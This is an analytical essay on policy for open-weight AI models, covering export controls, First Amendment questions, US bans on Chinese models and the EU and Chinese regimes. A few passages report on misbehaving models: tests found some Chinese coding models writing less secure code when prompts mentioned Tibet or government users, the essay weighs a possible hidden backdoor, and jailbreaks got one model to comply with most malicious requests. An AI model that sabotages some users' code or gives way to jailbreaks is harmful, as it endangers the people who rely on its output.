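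| Hosting | Download sites and cloud companies in its jurisdiction | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks and private copies |
| Use | Its own agencies, contractors and law-abiding companies | Criminals, foreign states and companies that don't know which model a product contains |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The chokepoint the United States has used most is chips.

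### Chips and training

American export controls have limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the leading importers of these chips as data centres there sold computing time to customers in China.

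The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil and the four Asian countries above, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

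That limit still allows modest projects. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on 1,024 H100s in eight weeks, so a Chinese company could do the same on 750 rented chips in about 11 weeks. The rule matters more to developers near the frontier. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot, for example, can use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. But the rule does little about chips already inside China.

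The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, and Congress has not passed one. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

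Nobody can yet measure the rule's effect, because data centres already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The evidence on earlier controls is mixed. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, thinks hampering Chinese laboratories has not worked as hoped, given how many American companies use their models. Yet according to one estimate from November, Chinese developers were falling further behind, partly because they were struggling to rent American chips. Both could be right, because Chinese models are popular mainly for being cheap and good enough, and a developer can keep offering that without matching the best American models.

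Chip controls also affect developers of open and closed models alike. They slow a company whose free models American start-ups rely on as much as one that secretly works for the Chinese army, which is Amodei's main worry.

Distillation is harder to control than chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, says major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models. An American company can check its customers' identities, but these customers lied about theirs. The government could instead punish the developers afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July 2026, but officials had imposed none by mid-November, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, published in Hindustan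 Times.

American data-labelling companies also supply training data to Chinese developers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. This would be easier to stop, because the suppliers are subject to American law. But a restriction on sales would not keep open data such as the Common Pile from Chinese developers, who can download it as easily as American ones can.

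### What export law says about published weights

American export rules cover information as well as goods. Emailing a controlled design to a colleague abroad is an export, and giving it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But the rules exempt material that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this exemption, like a similar one in sanctions law, reflects the free-speech values of the First Amendment. The exemption is also practical, because requiring a licence for something anyone can download would protect nothing.

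The first attempt to control weights left that exemption in place. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule added a category to the export control list for the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about 16 times what the first Apertus needed. Companies would have needed a licence to export such weights to any country, except to recipients in 18 allied countries who met security standards. The rule would also have covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

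Open-weight models were exempt at any size. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) notes that nobody knew of an open-weight model above the threshold, and that closed models had historically been more advanced. The exemption therefore weakened the controls very little at the time. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, on the logic that a spy would gain little by stealing weights worse than those freely available. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control.

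BIS never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not be enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule on chips formally removed most of the earlier rule, including the category for weights. The export control list now has no category written for model weights.

### What the June 2026 order implies for downloads

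The Commerce Department has used export law to restrict two closed models. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. A second letter on 26 June let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5.

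According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was new in two ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and BIS had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

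The best argument against the order is that a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. This argument would not help a developer that wanted to publish its weights, because anyone who downloads them does receive the model. Access to weights is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. In that respect, the government would have a stronger case for stopping an American developer from uploading a model than it had against Anthropic.

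An order would have to arrive before a developer uploads the weights, though. Weights on a company's private servers are unpublished, so the exemption for published material does not protect them, but it probably does once the company has posted them for anyone to download. Whether a developer needs permission for the upload itself is unsettled. Officials would also have to know that a dangerous release was coming, because the kind of letter that Anthropic received goes to one company at a time. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control based on technical measures of capability, which would at least let all developers know whether it applied to them.

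None of these restrictions would stop Moonshot or Z.ai from releasing model weights. The United States could again claim jurisdiction over models made abroad with American technology, as the Diffusion Rule did, but it could not take back weights that a Chinese company had posted. In practice, export law currently restricts closed models more than open ones, since a single letter can take a closed model off the market.

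### Whether weights are protected speech

A developer ordered not to publish its model weights would probably argue that the First Amendment protects them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech.

American courts have faced a similar question about software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an encryption case, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

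Weights fit the second case better than the first. Nobody can read an idea from a file of billions of numbers, and most people download one to make it do something. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, which is close to what the court protected in *Junger*. A dataset of readable text has a stronger claim to protection than either, so a government would probably have a harder time in court if it tried to stop someone from publishing one.

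Whether a government can legally defend a restriction may depend on its reason for imposing it. A restriction based on tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks resembles the order in *Corley*, but one based on the political content of its output would be much harder to defend. This matters for Chinese models because a common complaint is that they repeat Communist Party propaganda.

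Vagle thinks any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts require them. When American law allows officials to license speech at all, it usually requires quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Those safeguards would protect developers from a regulator that left an application undecided. They would also limit the time the regulator had for tests, which would be a problem mainly for slow laboratory trials in biology.

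### What Washington has done about open models

In November 2026 a White House official told Reuters that "strong support" for open models had been the Trump administration's "clear and long-standing policy", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The administration's reasons are mostly economic, since open models give start-ups a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic.

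In July 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House would rather ban particular Chinese models on security grounds than ban them all, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's signature on the July letter, or with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. By mid-November the administration had not imposed such bans on American companies.

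On 4 August officials briefed the leading AI companies on a framework for testing new models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, cited sources who said the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, whose developers are to submit them voluntarily. Open-weight models are therefore exempt wherever they come from, which is consistent with both the Journal's report that American ones were exempt and Bloomberg's report that Chinese ones were. These details rest on what people familiar with the meeting told journalists, since the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

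The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that draws on American coverage, said open models could face review later if their abilities jumped. GLM-5.3 looked like such a jump only weeks afterwards, but in late November Reuters still described the exemption without mentioning any change.

Under the exemption, the government can still test open models after their release, because it can download them like anyone else. CAISI has tested Chinese models this way. But the government gives up the chance to see an American open model while it could still ask the developer to wait. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible approach at the time, saying that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the approval process. That is a fair warning about detailed technical rules, but a weaker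 objection to requiring a test, since testers can update their methods without a new law.

A separate accord may address some of the same issues. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Most of the signatories have released open-weight models. The companies have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones announced so far concern how companies supervise their models and include no criteria for when a company should decline to publish one.

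### Keeping Chinese models out of American systems

Once a Chinese model is public, governments can restrict only its hosting and use. Such restrictions could affect many ordinary businesses. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs its Chinese models only through American providers. Ordering those providers to stop hosting Chinese models would cut off many companies within days. It would not affect an attacker with a private copy or companies that run the models on their own machines, whose use is not included in OpenRouter's figures.

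The two House committees recommended narrower bans on 20 November. The bans would prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies.

The strongest evidence for these bans concerns computer code. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, cites several tests. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs, even when these topics were irrelevant to the task. The consultancy Booz Allen found that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that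 the user worked for the American government.

Both results could be accidental effects of training rather than sabotage, and the Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. But an agency has reason to avoid a model that writes worse code for government employees, whatever the cause. The findings support a ban in federal systems much more strongly than a ban for a food delivery company.

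Other findings are less relevant to open weights. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American models. That difference should matter to a company that runs a public chatbot, but it hardly matters to a criminal who has the weights and can remove the refusals anyway.

The committees compare Chinese models to the Chinese telephone equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison is partly right, because a company can build a product on a Chinese model and sell it under a new name, so customers may not know what they depend on. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to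 Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But a downloaded model will run indefinitely without its developer's help, while telephone equipment keeps needing parts and updates from its maker.

Companies can also reduce the danger without a ban. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, checks that model files are unaltered and uses several overlapping safeguards. Uren finds the committees' security case vague and thinks companies should take such precautions with any model, whatever its origin.

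The administration has considered the milder step of requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. That would cost little and would help customers who care. It might also mislead them, since a model's country of origin would not show how carefully the company has deployed it.

Restrictions on use do almost nothing to stop attackers. In September and October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House Homeland Security Committee presents this as an early warning about Chinese AI. The attack illustrates how an open model can be misused, but no rule about which models American companies may use would have prevented it.

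### How Europe and China treat open releases

The EU's AI Act exempts most open-source general-purpose models from some of its requirements, but not the most powerful ones. Developers of exempt models do not have to write the technical documentation that the Act requires of others, but they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but does not have to release the training data.

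The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Olmo 3 and the first Apertus fall below that threshold. The EU therefore places its strictest requirements on developers of powerful open models, which the American testing framework leaves out.

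The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is much weaker once people have downloaded an open model. The Commission has some influence over Chinese developers, because many want European customers. DeepSeek, for example, has published a summary of its training data, although a poor one.

Europe also has an economic reason to restrict open models only lightly. It has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has roughly 75%, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet*. The Center cites an estimate that building a world-leading closed model would cost Europe more than €800 billion over three years, and concludes that Europe's best hope is to become a leading supplier of open models.

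China promotes open releases as national policy. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing power help developers offer their models cheaply. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public inside the country, so they constrain domestic chatbots far more than models downloaded abroad.

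China's support for open models may have limits. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. The committee wants to persuade Americans not to depend on China, so it has a reason to emphasise such reports. Chinese companies were still releasing leading open-weight models in autumn 2026.

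If China stopped releasing open models, that would slow the spread of powerful ones more than anything the United States has tried. It would also hurt every company that expects a new version of Qwen or Kimi. The possibility gives some support to Amodei's hope that China would take part in global testing, since a government willing to hold back a model for strategic reasons might also hold one back for safety. But China could restrict only foreigners and let its own army use the model.

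### The compromises on offer

Several proposals try to reduce the dangers without giving up open models. The Manhattan Institute suggests that Congress protect American AI companies from antitrust law if they promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies want this protection so that they can share information about security threats, including distillation, without being accused of collusion.

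The schedule addresses a weakness in American releases. Developers choose Chinese models partly because they can count on the next version, whereas American companies publish weights irregularly and keep even their older models closed. The exchange would also give closed-model companies a reason to publish regardless of their current strategy. Meta's decisions to release Llama and later to stop both depended on its strategy at the time.

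The two House committees would rather fund American open models directly. Their national initiative would offer developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and the promise of government customers. It would also give them access to leading American models for training, which amounts to legal distillation. Bessent has proposed a third approach, an independent regulator in which AI companies would have a large say over safety reviews. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that regulates American stockbrokers.

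| Proposal | Main cost | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases | Companies lose some exclusive products, and rivals who may cooperate on security could collude on other things | Companies that decline the deal, and all foreign developers |
| A national open-weight initiative | Public money, and lost sales for the companies whose models others may copy | Attackers, who could use the new models too |
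| A regulator with industry involvement | The largest companies could write rules that suit themselves | Foreign developers, unless it controls access to the American market |
| Federal bans on Chinese models | Agencies and contractors pay more or use weaker models | Private companies, attackers and other countries |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Some companies may drop good models to avoid embarrassment | Companies that do not know what their suppliers use |

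The Manhattan Institute admits that its plan works only for a narrow range of models: those good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from their developer's best product not to give away its secrets. That range may be narrower than the Institute suggests, because an American model that matched GLM-5.3 in general ability might well match it in hacking too.

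The result would depend on the standard the evaluators used. If they failed any model that could seriously help a hacker, the companies might have little to publish that anyone would choose over a Chinese model. If they counted only the danger a model added to what people could already download, a model equal to GLM-5.3 would pass easily. But the most permissive developer anywhere would in effect set the American standard, and that standard would loosen each time the developer released a stronger model.
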